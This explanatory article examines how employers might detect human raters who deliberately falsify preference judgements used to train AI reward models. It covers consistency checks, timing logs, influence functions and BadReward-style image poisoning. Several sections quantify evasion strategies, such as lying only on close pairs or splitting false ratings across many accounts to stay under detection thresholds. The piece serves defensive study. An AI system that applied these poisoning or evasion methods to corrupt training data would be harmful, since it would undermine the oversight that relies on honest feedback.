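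None of these explanations involves dishonesty. The typical PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of the similar pairs, close to the overall rate, so a few bad raters cannot account for the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the difference between raters. Some raters who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Dismissing the least consistent raters would therefore mostly remove honest people who were unsure.

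Dismissing inconsistent raters would also change the results. In PluriHarms, when Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to differ by 15 points. Whatever the cause, an employer who filtered out inconsistent raters to improve data quality would get a stricter definition of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

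For disguised raters, the test can point in the wrong direction. Suppose an honest rater would choose response A with probability $p$ each time they saw a certain pair. The chance that they make the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 82% if $p$ is 0.9 and 58% if $p$ is 0.7. A disguised rater who reverses one choice in ten at random would bring the 82% down to 70%, which a long series of repeated pairs might reveal. But one who always picks the response that favours a certain medicine makes the same choice 100% of the time on pairs about that medicine. This rater looks more consistent than any honest colleague, so an employer who gave consistent raters more weight in training would increase the influence of the false choices.

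Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can miss a similar problem with honest raters. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question.

The test could be more useful if the employer changed the detail that a disguised rater cares about. The employer could show the same two responses again with a rival's product in place of the medicine, to see whether the rater's preference depends on the quality of the answer or the name. An honest rater who prefers the response with the clearer warning about side effects should prefer it under either name. Ghafouri and colleagues varied only the wording in their experiments, so their results do not show how well this would work. The employer would need to suspect beforehand that a rater has a stake in the medicine,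 and would have to avoid pairs where the new name makes a true statement false. Invented product names would avoid the second problem, but a rater with a stake in a real product would have no reason to lie about an invented one.

Repeated questions also take up time that raters could spend on new pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person rarely rates an item twice in the more widely used preference datasets. They argue that even a small set of repeated items would help. A small set is enough to estimate the raters' consistency as a group, but gives only a rough score for each individual. With 20 repeated pairs, the estimate for a rater whose true consistency is 82% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

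### Time, typing and patterns of answers

The software that raters work in can record how long they spend on each pair, which keys they press and whether they paste text, and it can take periodic screenshots. The simplest check compares the time spent with the length of the text. If two responses are 300 words each and a rater reads 250 words a minute, reading both takes about two and a half minutes. A rater who regularly chooses after 20 seconds cannot be reading them in full. Because people read at different speeds, a fairer check compares each rater's time with their own usual time for pairs of the same length.

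These records mainly show whether someone did the work. A typing log can show that a 200-word comment appeared all at once, and a screenshot can show a chatbot open in another window. The reviewers in Cox's investigation treated very fast completion as a sign of AI use only in combination with other signs. Each sign has innocent explanations, since a rater may draft comments in another program, recognise a familiar prompt or leave a pair open during lunch.

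A disguised rater can read both responses carefully, decide which is better and choose the other, and their time record will look the same as an honest rater's. The time they take to invent a reason may not reveal them either. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, people took about as long to explain a choice they had not made as to explain a real one, though they were not deliberately lying.

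Timing might help identify a disguised rater who skips the reading on the one topic where they have already decided which side to favour. The employer could look for a topic on which the rater is unusually fast compared with colleagues. Expertise would produce the same pattern, because a rater with medical training may judge medical answers faster than others do. Someone who knows about typing logs and screenshots can also evade them easily by retyping an AI-written comment from a phone that the software cannot see.

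The answers themselves are also a work record, and careless answers are often inconsistent with each other. In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) looked for inattentive people in nine surveys using only their answers, not timing or typing data. Their models learn without labels which answers usually occur together, then flag people whose answers don't fit the pattern. They tested the results against attention checks in eight of the surveys, such as an instruction to select a particular option.

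One of the models, a Chow-Liu tree, links each question to one other question that helps to predict it. If $x_j$ is a person's answer to question $j$, and $x_{\pi(j)}$ is their answer to the question linked to it, the probability of a full set of answers is

$$P(x) = P(x_{\text{first}})\prod_{j} P\big(x_j \mid x_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

where the product covers every question except the first. Suppose that among people who strongly agree that they enjoy parties, 60% strongly agree that they like meeting strangers and 2% strongly disagree. Someone who strongly agrees with the first statement and strongly disagrees with the second multiplies their total by 0.02 instead of 0.6. One such combination means little, but a person who answers at random will produce many.

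Another model, an autoencoder, compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and then reconstructs the answers from them. This works well only for answers that follow common patterns, so a large reconstruction error suggests inattention. If the model also learns to reproduce random answers, it can no longer distinguish inattentive people from the rest. To prevent this, the researchers trained one version while ignoring the 15% of people with the largest errors in each batch, which usually improved detection.

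Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), varied widely between surveys. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen inattentive person as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attentive one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Chow-Liu tree reached 0.88 on a personality survey, though only six of the 308 respondents had failed the attention checks. On a larger survey of political attitudes it reached 0.80, and the 100 people it rated most suspicious had all failed a check. On three of the four attention checks in a survey about COVID-19 headlines, it was barely better than chance.

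Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis found that the models did best on surveys with many overlapping questions, because attentive people's answers are then easier to predict. Survey size made no clear difference. Some of the variation may also come from the attention checks, which measure attention imperfectly.

The survey most similar to deliberate false rating had no attention checks. Among its 14,765 American high-school students, earlier research had identified 230 "mischievous" respondents, who gave extreme or implausible answers on purpose. The best models for detecting them had an AUC of about 0.75. Of the 230 students each model ranked as most suspicious, at most about 23 were mischievous. That is roughly six times as many as a random selection would contain, but it means that roughly 90% or more of the students flagged were not mischievous.

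A disguised rater would be harder to find than these students. The models detect incoherent answers, and a disguised rater's false choices follow a consistent plan. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis argue that people with unusual but coherent opinions are fairly safe from false accusations for the same reason. The method also needs everyone to answer the same questions, but raters on a large project mostly see different pairs. An employer could give all raters a common set of pairs, but a disguised rater might have no reason to lie on any of them.

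### Tracing a choice to its effect on the reward model

An employer can also trace false ratings back from the harm they cause. If a reward model has learned to favour long-winded answers, some of its training pairs must have caused this. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how much each pair contributed.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models. It requires a small set of trusted preference pairs in addition to the training data. For each training pair $d_i$, the method asks how the reward model's loss on the trusted pairs would change if $d_i$ counted for slightly more in training. The answer is approximately

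$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\;\nabla \ell(d_i)$$

Each $\nabla$ term is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The first is for the loss on the trusted pairs and the second for the loss on the training pair. $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model. A positive result means the training pair makes the model worse at predicting the trusted choices.

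Suppose a reward model has a single parameter that sets how much it rewards length, and $H$ is 2. The trusted pairs favour concise answers, so increasing the parameter raises the loss on them, with a gradient of 0.4. In one training pair, the rater chose the longer response, so increasing the parameter lowers the loss, with a gradient of −0.5. The pair's influence is −(0.4 × ½ × −0.5) = 0.1, which means that training on it moves the model away from the trusted choices. In another pair, the rater chose the shorter response and the gradient is 0.3. Its influence is −0.06, so training on it moves the model towards the trusted choices.

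A modern reward model has billions of parameters, so $H$ is far too large to calculate. Min and colleagues used an existing approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 training pairs, the compression took about 11 hours on their hardware, and calculating all the influences then took a minute and a half. They could quickly repeat that calculation with a different trusted set.

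To test influence functions, they trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Influence functions detected the flipped pairs with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods they tried. At the same false positive rate, influence functions found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did when it judged the responses directly, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

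Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original HH-RLHF labels, without flipping any. They took the 100 pairs that did the most harm, measured against a trusted set of concise answers, and had people check the labels. The checkers considered 47 of the labels wrong, agreed with 38 and called the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they considered 13 labels wrong.

The trusted set largely determines what the method can find. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but the researchers had selected them to oppose the bias they were looking for, using concise answers to find a preference for length. When they took the trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620. An employer worried about a medicine would therefore need reliable judgements on pairs about that medicine, similar in style to the training data, so the method is only partly label-free.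 If a disguised rater had supplied the trusted judgements, the method would make honest choices look harmful.

Min and colleagues scored individual pairs, but an employer could average the scores of all the pairs one person judged. If the influence scores of honest and false choices followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 would put their centres about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A disguised rater who falsified one choice in ten would then have an average score 0.12 standard deviations above an honest rater's. Random variation would hide this difference over 100 pairs, but over 1,000 pairs the difference would be nearly four times the standard error.

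However, this calculation assumes that all honest raters have the same average, and an honest rater who likes detailed answers would also score high on a test for length bias. In a separate simulation, Min and colleagues used influence functions to help a non-expert rater adopt an expert's priorities. The non-expert was sincere and only weighted qualities such as correctness and brevity differently, but the method still identified choices that pulled the reward model away from the expert's. A high influence score shows that a choice conflicts with the trusted judgements, whatever the reason.

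A simpler approach is to train a reward model on clean data and flag the choices that differ most from its predictions. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested this on image-generation models as a defence against their own attack, BadReward. Their attacker contributes doctored images for raters to compare. The images look normal to people, but small changes to their pixels make the reward model detect something else, such as eyeglasses. In a small study, honest raters preferred the doctored images to deliberately inferior ones in 91.67% of pairs. Training on these choices teaches the reward model to favour eyeglasses whenever a prompt contains the word "old".

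The researchers tried two scores based on a clean reward model, one for how low it rated the chosen image and one for how little it preferred that image to the rejected one. Their AUCs were 0.657 and 0.670. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the scores caught only 8.6% and 4.5% of the doctored pairs. The second score did slightly worse than flagging 5% of pairs at random, despite its higher AUC. An AUC covers every threshold, including ones that flag half of the honest data, but an employer can use only strict ones.

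Four other detectors looked for unusual image features instead of using the reward scores. The best had an AUC of 0.808 and caught 23.8% of the doctored pairs at the same false positive rate. Duan and colleagues caution that it may have worked partly by identifying which program generated the images.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs are doctored, the same 2% used in most of the experiments. At a detection rate of 8.6%, the detector would flag about 17 of them, along with 490 clean pairs. About 3% of the flagged pairs would be doctored, so checking them by hand would be only slightly more productive than checking pairs at random.

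The raters in this scenario are honest and the images are false, so the results do not measure how well the detectors would find a disguised rater. A clean reward model might be better at detecting false choices between ordinary responses, because the rater would be choosing a response that really is worse. But honest raters often disagree with reward models too. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, an employer would have to flag only the largest disagreements, and a disguised rater can avoid those by lying only when the two responses are close in quality.

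## How raters disguise themselves, and which checks fail

Each check reduces a rater's work to a few numbers, such as an agreement rate or a count of mismatches, and flags raters whose numbers are unusual. A disguised rater keeps those numbers ordinary while giving some false ratings. Researchers have tested several disguises on crowdsourced labels and in a simulation of academic peer review, but none of the tests below involved people rating AI responses.

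### Honest work on most items

The simplest disguise is to rate honestly nearly all the time. Suppose a rater picks the response that most people prefer on 80% of pairs, and then inverts one choice in ten. An inverted choice matches the majority only when the rater's real judgement would have missed it, so the rater's accuracy becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Many honest raters could have 74% accuracy, including the careful rater with minority views in the earlier example. The more accurate a rater's judgment, the more choices they can invert without standing out. A rater with 90% accuracy could invert one choice in five and still score 74%.

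An employer with a record of the rater's earlier work could notice the drop from 80% to 74%. Over 400 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a six-point drop is unlikely to be chance. But if the rater falsifies choices from the first day, the employer has no record of 80% accuracy to compare with.

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how disguised raters affect the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with other raters. The researchers added artificial raters to three crowdsourcing datasets in which each item had two possible labels. A program chose the artificial raters' labels to change as many final answers as possible while keeping their estimated reliability high. These raters agreed with honest raters on items where the majority was too large to overturn, and lied on the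 others.

In one dataset, raters judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment. When 27% of the raters were false, they changed nearly half of the final answers. Raters who always contradicted the majority, or who answered at random, changed very few. Even two false raters, giving 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the answers. In another test with 5% false raters, the Dawid-Skene model gave them high reliability scores compared with the honest ones.

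The attack changed at most about 2% of the answers in a dataset of tweets about companies, where each tweet had 20 labels. Each photograph had about eight. Most public preference datasets have even fewer, with one judgement per pair.

However, the program had access to every honest label before it chose the false ones, which an ordinary rater does not. When it had the labels for only some of the items, its advantage over the cruder attacks shrank. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that counting changed answers overstates the harm, because some of the changes corrected wrong answers.

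Tahmasebian and colleagues tested a simpler attack that requires no knowledge of other people's labels. Each false rater gave the correct answer with a fixed probability and the wrong answer otherwise. Under majority voting, any correct answers from the false raters reduced the damage. Under methods that estimate raters' reliability, a small share of correct answers increased the damage because it made the false raters look credible. Beyond a certain point, more correct answers helped the employer more than the attacker. The most damaging share varied so much between methods and datasets that an attacker might not find it easily.

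In another version of the attack, the false raters lied only about a chosen 10% or 20% of the items. As the number of false raters grew, accuracy fell on the chosen items but rose across the whole dataset, because the false raters were honest about everything else. The Dawid-Skene model was one of the best of the eight methods against general attacks but among the weakest against this one. It gives each rater a single confusion matrix for everything they rate, so a rater who is accurate on ordinary items is also trusted on the targeted ones. Its performance began to recover only when the attackers targeted a large share of the items.

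The same disguise works on numerical scores. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a dataset in which people scored the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. With 10% false raters, the final scores of the targeted texts moved by about 9.7 points (the square root of the average squared change). The false raters kept each score within the range of honest scores for that text, and they gave up on texts whose scores they could not shift much. When they made up 20% of the raters, two standard methods for combining scores treated them as more reliable than the honest raters.

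Fang and colleagues then tried removing the raters whose absence would change the results most. This reduced the error considerably, but the employer had to know how many false raters there were. The method might also remove an honest expert whose disagreement with everyone else has a large effect on the results.

### False ratings only on close pairs

A rater can choose to lie on pairs where lying does less to lower their agreement with honest raters. Suppose a majority share $p$ of honest raters prefer response A. An honest rater agrees with another randomly chosen honest rater on that pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a rater who always picks the less popular response agrees with probability $1-p$.

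On a clear pair, where 90% of raters prefer A, an honest choice matches another rater's 82% of the time on average, and a false choice of B matches 10% of the time, a drop of 72 percentage points. On a close pair, where 55% prefer A, the rates are 50.5% and 45%, a drop of 5.5 points. Falsifying 13 close pairs therefore lowers a rater's agreement about as much as falsifying one clear pair. If 40 of a rater's 400 choices are false, their overall agreement rate falls by 7.2 points when the false choices are all on clear pairs, but by only about half a point when they are all on close ones.

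Comments are little help in detecting disguised raters on close pairs. An honest rater will often praise both responses, and such a comment is consistent with either choice.

Lying only on close pairs limits what a rater can achieve. A rater who wants a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine has to prefer responses that most people would consider clearly worse. Close pairs suit a rater who wants to promote a brand, a political opinion or a style of writing, because two responses can be equally good and still differ on that point.

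The direction of the choices could still reveal this rater. Suppose 40 of the close pairs concern one medicine and honest raters favour it about half the time. An honest rater would favour it on about 20 pairs, with a standard deviation of about three. Someone who favoured it on all 40 would stand out, but 26 is less than two standard deviations above the average. So the rater could add about six false choices without looking unusual, and an honest rater who likes the medicine might well have the same total.

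### Comments that match the false rating

Comparing ratings with comments won't expose a false rating if the comment supports it. Writing such comments used to take effort, but a language model can quickly produce a detailed case for either response.

People doing paid online work have used chatbots for years. In 2023, Scientific American described a study in which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked workers on the crowdsourcing website Mechanical Turk to write summaries. About a third of the summaries showed signs of ChatGPT use, though the study covered only 46 responses.

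A June 2026 report in New Scientist, summarised by HuffPost Greece, quotes people paid to train AI models. One of them, under the name Alice, said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI, but that only the most careless people were caught. She said anyone who knows the usual signs of AI writing can tell a chatbot to avoid them. Another, called Bob, had used AI himself before being promoted to a job that involved catching others. He looked at screenshots taken at random moments, which showed folders whose names suggested AI use and chatbots open in other tabs. Neither the signs of AI writing nor the screenshots would show whether a rating was false.

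Many people use AI for reasons unrelated to sabotage. A third worker, Carol, was afraid of losing her income, so she first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines and later gave it more and more of the work. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) cites estimates that 15% to 21% of peer reviews at recent leading academic conferences show signs of help from a language model. If raters used AI at similar rates, AI-written comments would be far too common to identify the few raters who were falsifying their choices.

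Xing and Brian are more worried about a disguise that needs no AI. In one method of dishonest reviewing they list, researchers draft the review of their own paper and a friendly reviewer submits it. The review is specific and technically correct, and software that detects AI writing cannot flag it because a person wrote it. A company that pays raters to favour its product could supply their comments in the same way. The reviewer might also raise a few minor faults but still recommend the paper. A rater could likewise mention the dangerous dose but treat it as unimportant, which could satisfy a check that compares the topics of several raters' comments.

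A rater whose comments always match could become conspicuous for having too few mismatches. If honest raters produced mismatches at the 18.6% rate of the tourism reviews, the chance of an honest rater having none in 50 comments would be

$$(1-0.186)^{50} \approx 0.00003$$

or about one in 29,000. An employer could flag unusually low counts as well as high ones. But careful raters who follow detailed guidelines may have far fewer mismatches than tourists do, and honest people who use AI to write their comments would also have low counts. Disguised raters could avoid the problem by using AI only for their false ratings.

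### Imitating a real minority

A disguised rater may also copy the choices of an honest minority. Suppose 10% of people sincerely think a certain medicine deserves wider use, and they pick the response more favourable to it whenever two responses are otherwise similar. A rater paid by the manufacturer can make the same choices and give the same reasons. A comparison with other raters will show that the paid rater disagrees with the majority on this subject, but so does every honest member of the minority.

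The employer might notice that the minority is too large. In a group of 500 raters, the employer would expect about 50 to hold the view, with a standard deviation of about seven. If 70 people rate as though they hold it, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The excess suggests that about 20 of them are imitating the others, but the employer can't tell from the count which ones they are, and dismissing all 70 would remove about 50 honest people.

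This comparison also requires a good estimate of how common the view is among the kind of people who become raters. A survey of the general public may not provide one, because medically trained raters could have good reasons to think better of the medicine than the public does.

This protection limits the imitator, who can promote only what some honest people already believe and has to behave like those people on related subjects. An honest enthusiast for one medicine might favour similar medicines from other companies, so a rater who praises one brand but not its equivalents imitates that enthusiast poorly.

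### Spreading false ratings over many raters

Any threshold leaves some room below it. Suppose an employer flags a rater whose mismatches exceed the expected number by three standard deviations. If the innocent mismatch rate is $q$ and the rater completes $n$ ratings, the expected number is $nq$ and the room for extra mismatches is

$$h = 3\sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 18.6%, an honest rater produces about 74 mismatches in 400 ratings, with a standard deviation of 7.8, so a disguised rater can hide about 23 more. In 10,000 ratings, an honest rater produces 1,860 mismatches, with a standard deviation of 38.9, and a disguised rater can hide about 117 more. That is only five times as many extra mismatches in 25 times as many ratings, because chance variation grows with the square root of the number of ratings. The extra mismatches a rater can hide fall from 5.8% to 1.2% of all ratings, so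 longer records make disguised raters easier for the employer to detect.

The number of false ratings can be slightly larger than these figures, because about 18.6% of the falsified ratings would have been mismatches anyway. The 23 extra mismatches correspond to about 29 false ratings with honest comments, and 117 to about 143. However, a rater who falsified that many would still be flagged about half the time, because their innocent mismatches also vary by chance, so a cautious rater would falsify fewer.

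A group can get around the square-root law by dividing the work. If $k$ raters share the $n$ ratings equally, each has room for $3\sqrt{(n/k)\,q(1-q)}$ extra mismatches, and the total for the group is

$$k \times 3\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}\,q(1-q)} \;=\; \sqrt{k}\times 3\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}$$

Splitting the work among $k$ people therefore multiplies the number of extra mismatches they can hide by $\sqrt{k}$. One rater with 10,000 ratings can hide 117 extra mismatches, but 25 raters with 400 ratings each can hide about 584 in total. The organiser needs 25 cooperative people or 25 accounts.

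If the employer combined the records of those 25 raters, the 584 extra mismatches would put the total 15 standard deviations above the expected number. But the employer would have to know which records to combine. An employer could group raters by recruiter or starting date, or add up everyone's mismatches on one topic and see whether they favour one side. Methods for detecting coordinated raters, such as the one by Traganitis and Giannakis, might also find the group, but they have little data to compare when the conspirators rarely judge the same pairs.

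The square-root law also assumes that all honest raters have the same mismatch rate. Suppose their true rates vary around 18.6% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, because some people write more clearly or work on easier subjects. The employer then has to widen the threshold to avoid flagging honest people. The wider threshold leaves room for about 43 extra mismatches in 400 ratings and about 900 in 10,000. More ratings average out chance but not real differences between people, so the room eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of ratings. To restore the square-root law, the employer would have to account for those differences, for example by comparing raters only with others who judged similar pairs.

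### Adapting to a known check

Once raters know what an employer measures, they can adjust their work to it. To prevent this, the instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to reveal why they suspect AI use. Secrecy may not last, because employers recruit reviewers from among the raters. Bob knew how to get around the rules before it became his job to enforce them, and he could take what he learned about the checks to his next employer.

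Raters can also learn to disguise themselves through trial and error. The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment called DeepPois on crowd-sensing, in which many people send in measurements from their own devices. The false participants could see only their own measurements and the results that the system announced. After each attempt, they used reinforcement learning to improve their strategy while evading the method that estimated who was reliable. They became more successful with more attempts and eventually outperformed two simpler attacks. The attackers in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* don't know how the system combines labels, and they choose which items to label as well as how to label them.

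Raters of AI responses have less to learn from. They usually don't see the combined results, and the finished chatbot comes out months later and reflects many people's work. If the employer assigns the pairs, raters also can't choose which items to rate. But they do learn whether they have kept their jobs, and some learn more from warnings or quality scores. An employer could delay this feedback or keep it vague, but that would be hard on honest raters, who need to know what they are doing wrong.

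### When one disguise spoils another

A rater facing several checks needs several disguises, and these can interfere with each other. Xing and Brian found an example when they simulated collusion in peer review. At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and software uses the bids to help assign the papers. Some reviewers now recruit strangers on social media and agree to bid for each other's papers and give them high scores.

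Conferences don't publish their bids, so the researchers simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, and made 5% of the reviewers colluders. They tested four kinds of detector, which looked for unusual bidding, dense clusters of bids, reviewers who bid for each other's papers, and poor matches between a paper and its reviewer's past work. Each detector flagged 5% of honest reviewers.

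They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged people who are colluders, and is 1 for a perfect detector. No detector scored above 0.322 against any of the strategies. At this false positive rate, even a detector that caught every colluder would score only about 0.68, so 0.322 is not quite as bad as it sounds. It means that the detector caught about 37% of the colluders and that about 28% of the people it flagged were colluders.

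Some colluders hid their dishonest bids among many ordinary bids on similar papers. This raised the score of the detector that looks for mutual bids from 0.156 to 0.322, the best score, although the researchers had expected the disguise to help the colluders. By bidding more widely, the colluders had also created accidental exchanges with honest authors, and the detector counted these too.

Another group of colluders avoided mutual bids by forming a ring, in which each person helped the next. This cut the same detector's score to 0.032, but each member received fewer inflated reviews. The rings pushed 13 honest papers out of the conference, compared with 51 for the pairs who hid among ordinary bids. The most successful colluders combined the disguises and also made themselves look well matched to the papers. No detector scored above 0.216 against them, and they got the paper they wanted 67%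 of the time.

Xing and Brian conclude only that detectors relying on one signal fail. They expect detectors that combine signals to do better, but did not test one. Their colluders always choose the best strategy for themselves, so real colluders may be easier to catch.

Raters of AI responses usually cannot bid for pairs, so these scores don't apply to them. But their disguises could conflict in similar ways. If a rater works carefully on most subjects, their odd choices about one medicine are more noticeable. A rater who uses AI to make every comment match its rating can end up with suspiciously few mismatches.

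Combining several weak checks could catch many more disguised raters than using one alone. Suppose disguised raters score, on average, one standard deviation above honest raters on each of four independent checks. At a false positive rate of 5%, a single check would catch about 26% of them. Adding the four scores together would put their average two standard deviations above that of honest raters, and catch about 64%. In practice the checks are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, and a rater who knew about all four could try to look ordinary on each.

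### Raters whom no test can separate

Sometimes no combination of checks can distinguish a disguised rater from an honest one. An employer's records on a rater may include ratings, comments and timing. If all the records on a disguised rater have the same probability distribution as those on some honest rater, then any test based on them, however sophisticated, flags the two raters with equal probability.

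The limit also applies to imperfect imitations. Let $P$ be the distribution of the honest rater's records, $Q$ that of the disguised rater's, and $\delta$ the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. Then for every test,

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{flag}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{flag}) + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.02 and the test flags the kind of honest rater being imitated 1% of the time, it can flag the disguised rater at most 3% of the time. Longer records usually increase $\delta$, because small differences add up over many ratings, but they don't help if the imitation is exact.

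Despite this argument, a check can still be useful when the honest raters being imitated are rare. Suppose a project has 980 honest raters, of whom ten hold an unusual view, and 20 disguised raters who imitate those ten perfectly. A test that flags everyone with the view catches all 20 disguised raters, and its false positive rate is only about 1%. But a third of the 30 people it flags are honest, and nothing in the records shows which ones. If 200 honest raters held the view, more than 90% of those flagged would be honest.

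A perfect imitator also does no more harm than the honest rater they resemble, since the reward model learns the same things from both. Imitators do damage by adding to the number of raters who express a view. If 20 imitators copy ten raters who sincerely hold a view, that view has three times as much influence on the training.

Only new data can separate such people, and only if it would differ between disguised and honest raters. Financial records might show that a company pays some of the 30. Choices a rater made before having any stake in the medicine could reveal that their opinion changed when the payments began. Shared devices or bank accounts might connect raters who claim to be strangers. It could also help to ask raters, without warning, to compare the same pair of responses with a rival's medicine in place of the original.

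New data can become less useful once raters know about them. A rater who expects pairs with substituted names can prepare for them, but will find it harder to change old choices or payment records.

The table below shows how the main checks perform against each disguise. Most entries are inferences from how the checks work, because the experiments tested only some of the combinations.

| Disguise | Agreement with other raters | Ratings compared with comments | Direction of choices on one topic | Time and typing records | Comparison with trusted judgements |
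|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on most items | Usually fails; the rater looks slightly less accurate | Can work if the comments are honest and the record is long | Can work if the employer picks the right topic | Fails | Can work with trusted pairs on that topic |
| False ratings only on close pairs | Fails | Weak; comments often praise both responses | Works only if the choices are very one-sided | Fails | Weak; honest raters disagree on these pairs too |
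| Comments that match the false rating | Unaffected by the disguise | Fails, unless mismatches become suspiciously rare | Unaffected if it uses only the choices | May reveal AI use, but not false ratings | Unaffected by the disguise |
| Imitation of a real minority | Finds the minority, including its honest members | Fails | Finds the same lean in honest members | Fails | Shows disagreement, not dishonesty |
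| False ratings spread over many raters | Fails for individuals; may find groups that share many pairs | Fails for individuals; can work on combined records | Can work on combined records | Fails, unless it links the accounts | Can work, because it can score pairs instead of people |
| Adaptation to a known check | Weakens as raters learn the threshold | Fails once raters match their comments | Weakens if raters know the topic | Fails against raters who know what is recorded | Holds up better if the trusted pairs stay secret |

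## How this differs from shilling attacks on recommender systems

Websites that recommend films, books or products rely on ratings from their users, and a seller can profit by faking some of them. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to raise or lower the rank of chosen items. Researchers have been building detectors for fake profiles since the mid-2000s, and some of these work without labels. The best-known label-free detectors may not work for an employer checking preference data, because they depend on features of fake profiles that a hired rater's work usually lacks.

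### How a fake profile promotes an item

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's opinion of an item from other people's ratings. The neighbourhood-based version bases the prediction on the users whose past ratings are most similar to that person's. In an example from the teaching slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, Alice has rated four items on a scale of 1 to 5, and the recommender has to predict her rating of a fifth item, the target.

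| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation between each user's ratings and Alice's. If $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, $\bar r_u$ is that user's average, and $a$ stands for Alice, the correlation over the items they have both rated is

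$$w_{au} = \frac{\sum_i (r_{ai}-\bar r_a)(r_{ui}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{ai}-\bar r_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{ui}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two people's ratings rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The recommender in this example copies the rating of the most similar user. Without the fake profile, that user is User 2, and the recommender predicts that Alice would rate the target 2. The fake profile matches Alice more closely, so it replaces User 2 and raises the prediction to 5.

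Real recommenders average over many neighbours, so an attacker needs more than one profile. If 20 equally similar neighbours all rated the target 2, and five fake profiles that rated it 5 replaced five of them, the prediction would rise to 2.75.

*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) describes several ways to build fake profiles. All of them give the target item the highest possible rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants it recommended less. The rest of the profile is mostly filler, meaning ratings of ordinary items that make the profile resemble a real user's. In a random attack, the filler ratings vary around the average for the whole site. In an average attack, they vary around each item's own average, which works better but requires more knowledge of the site. A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for a few bestsellers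 that many real users have also rated. It is nearly as effective as an average attack, and anyone can look up the bestsellers.

Williams tested these attacks on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Adding fake profiles equal in number to 5% of the real ones raised the target film's predicted rating by 1.4 points, enough to take a film from the site's average of 3.6 to the maximum of 5. The dataset has so few users that 1% is nine profiles.

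### Detectors for fake profiles

Chirita and colleagues proposed two of the classic detectors in 2005. One measures how far a user's ratings depart from the average for each item, and gives more weight to items with few ratings. For a user $u$ who has rated $N_u$ items, it is

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i \frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. The name stands for Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement. Suppose an obscure film has ten ratings that average 2. A rating of 5 adds 3/10, or 0.3, to the sum. A rating one point away from the average of a film with 200 ratings adds only 0.005. A profile that promotes an obscure film therefore stands out, but so does a real user with a passion for bad films.

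The other detector calculates a user's average similarity to their nearest neighbours, typically the closest 25. Fake profiles that a program builds from one recipe resemble one another more than real people's profiles do.

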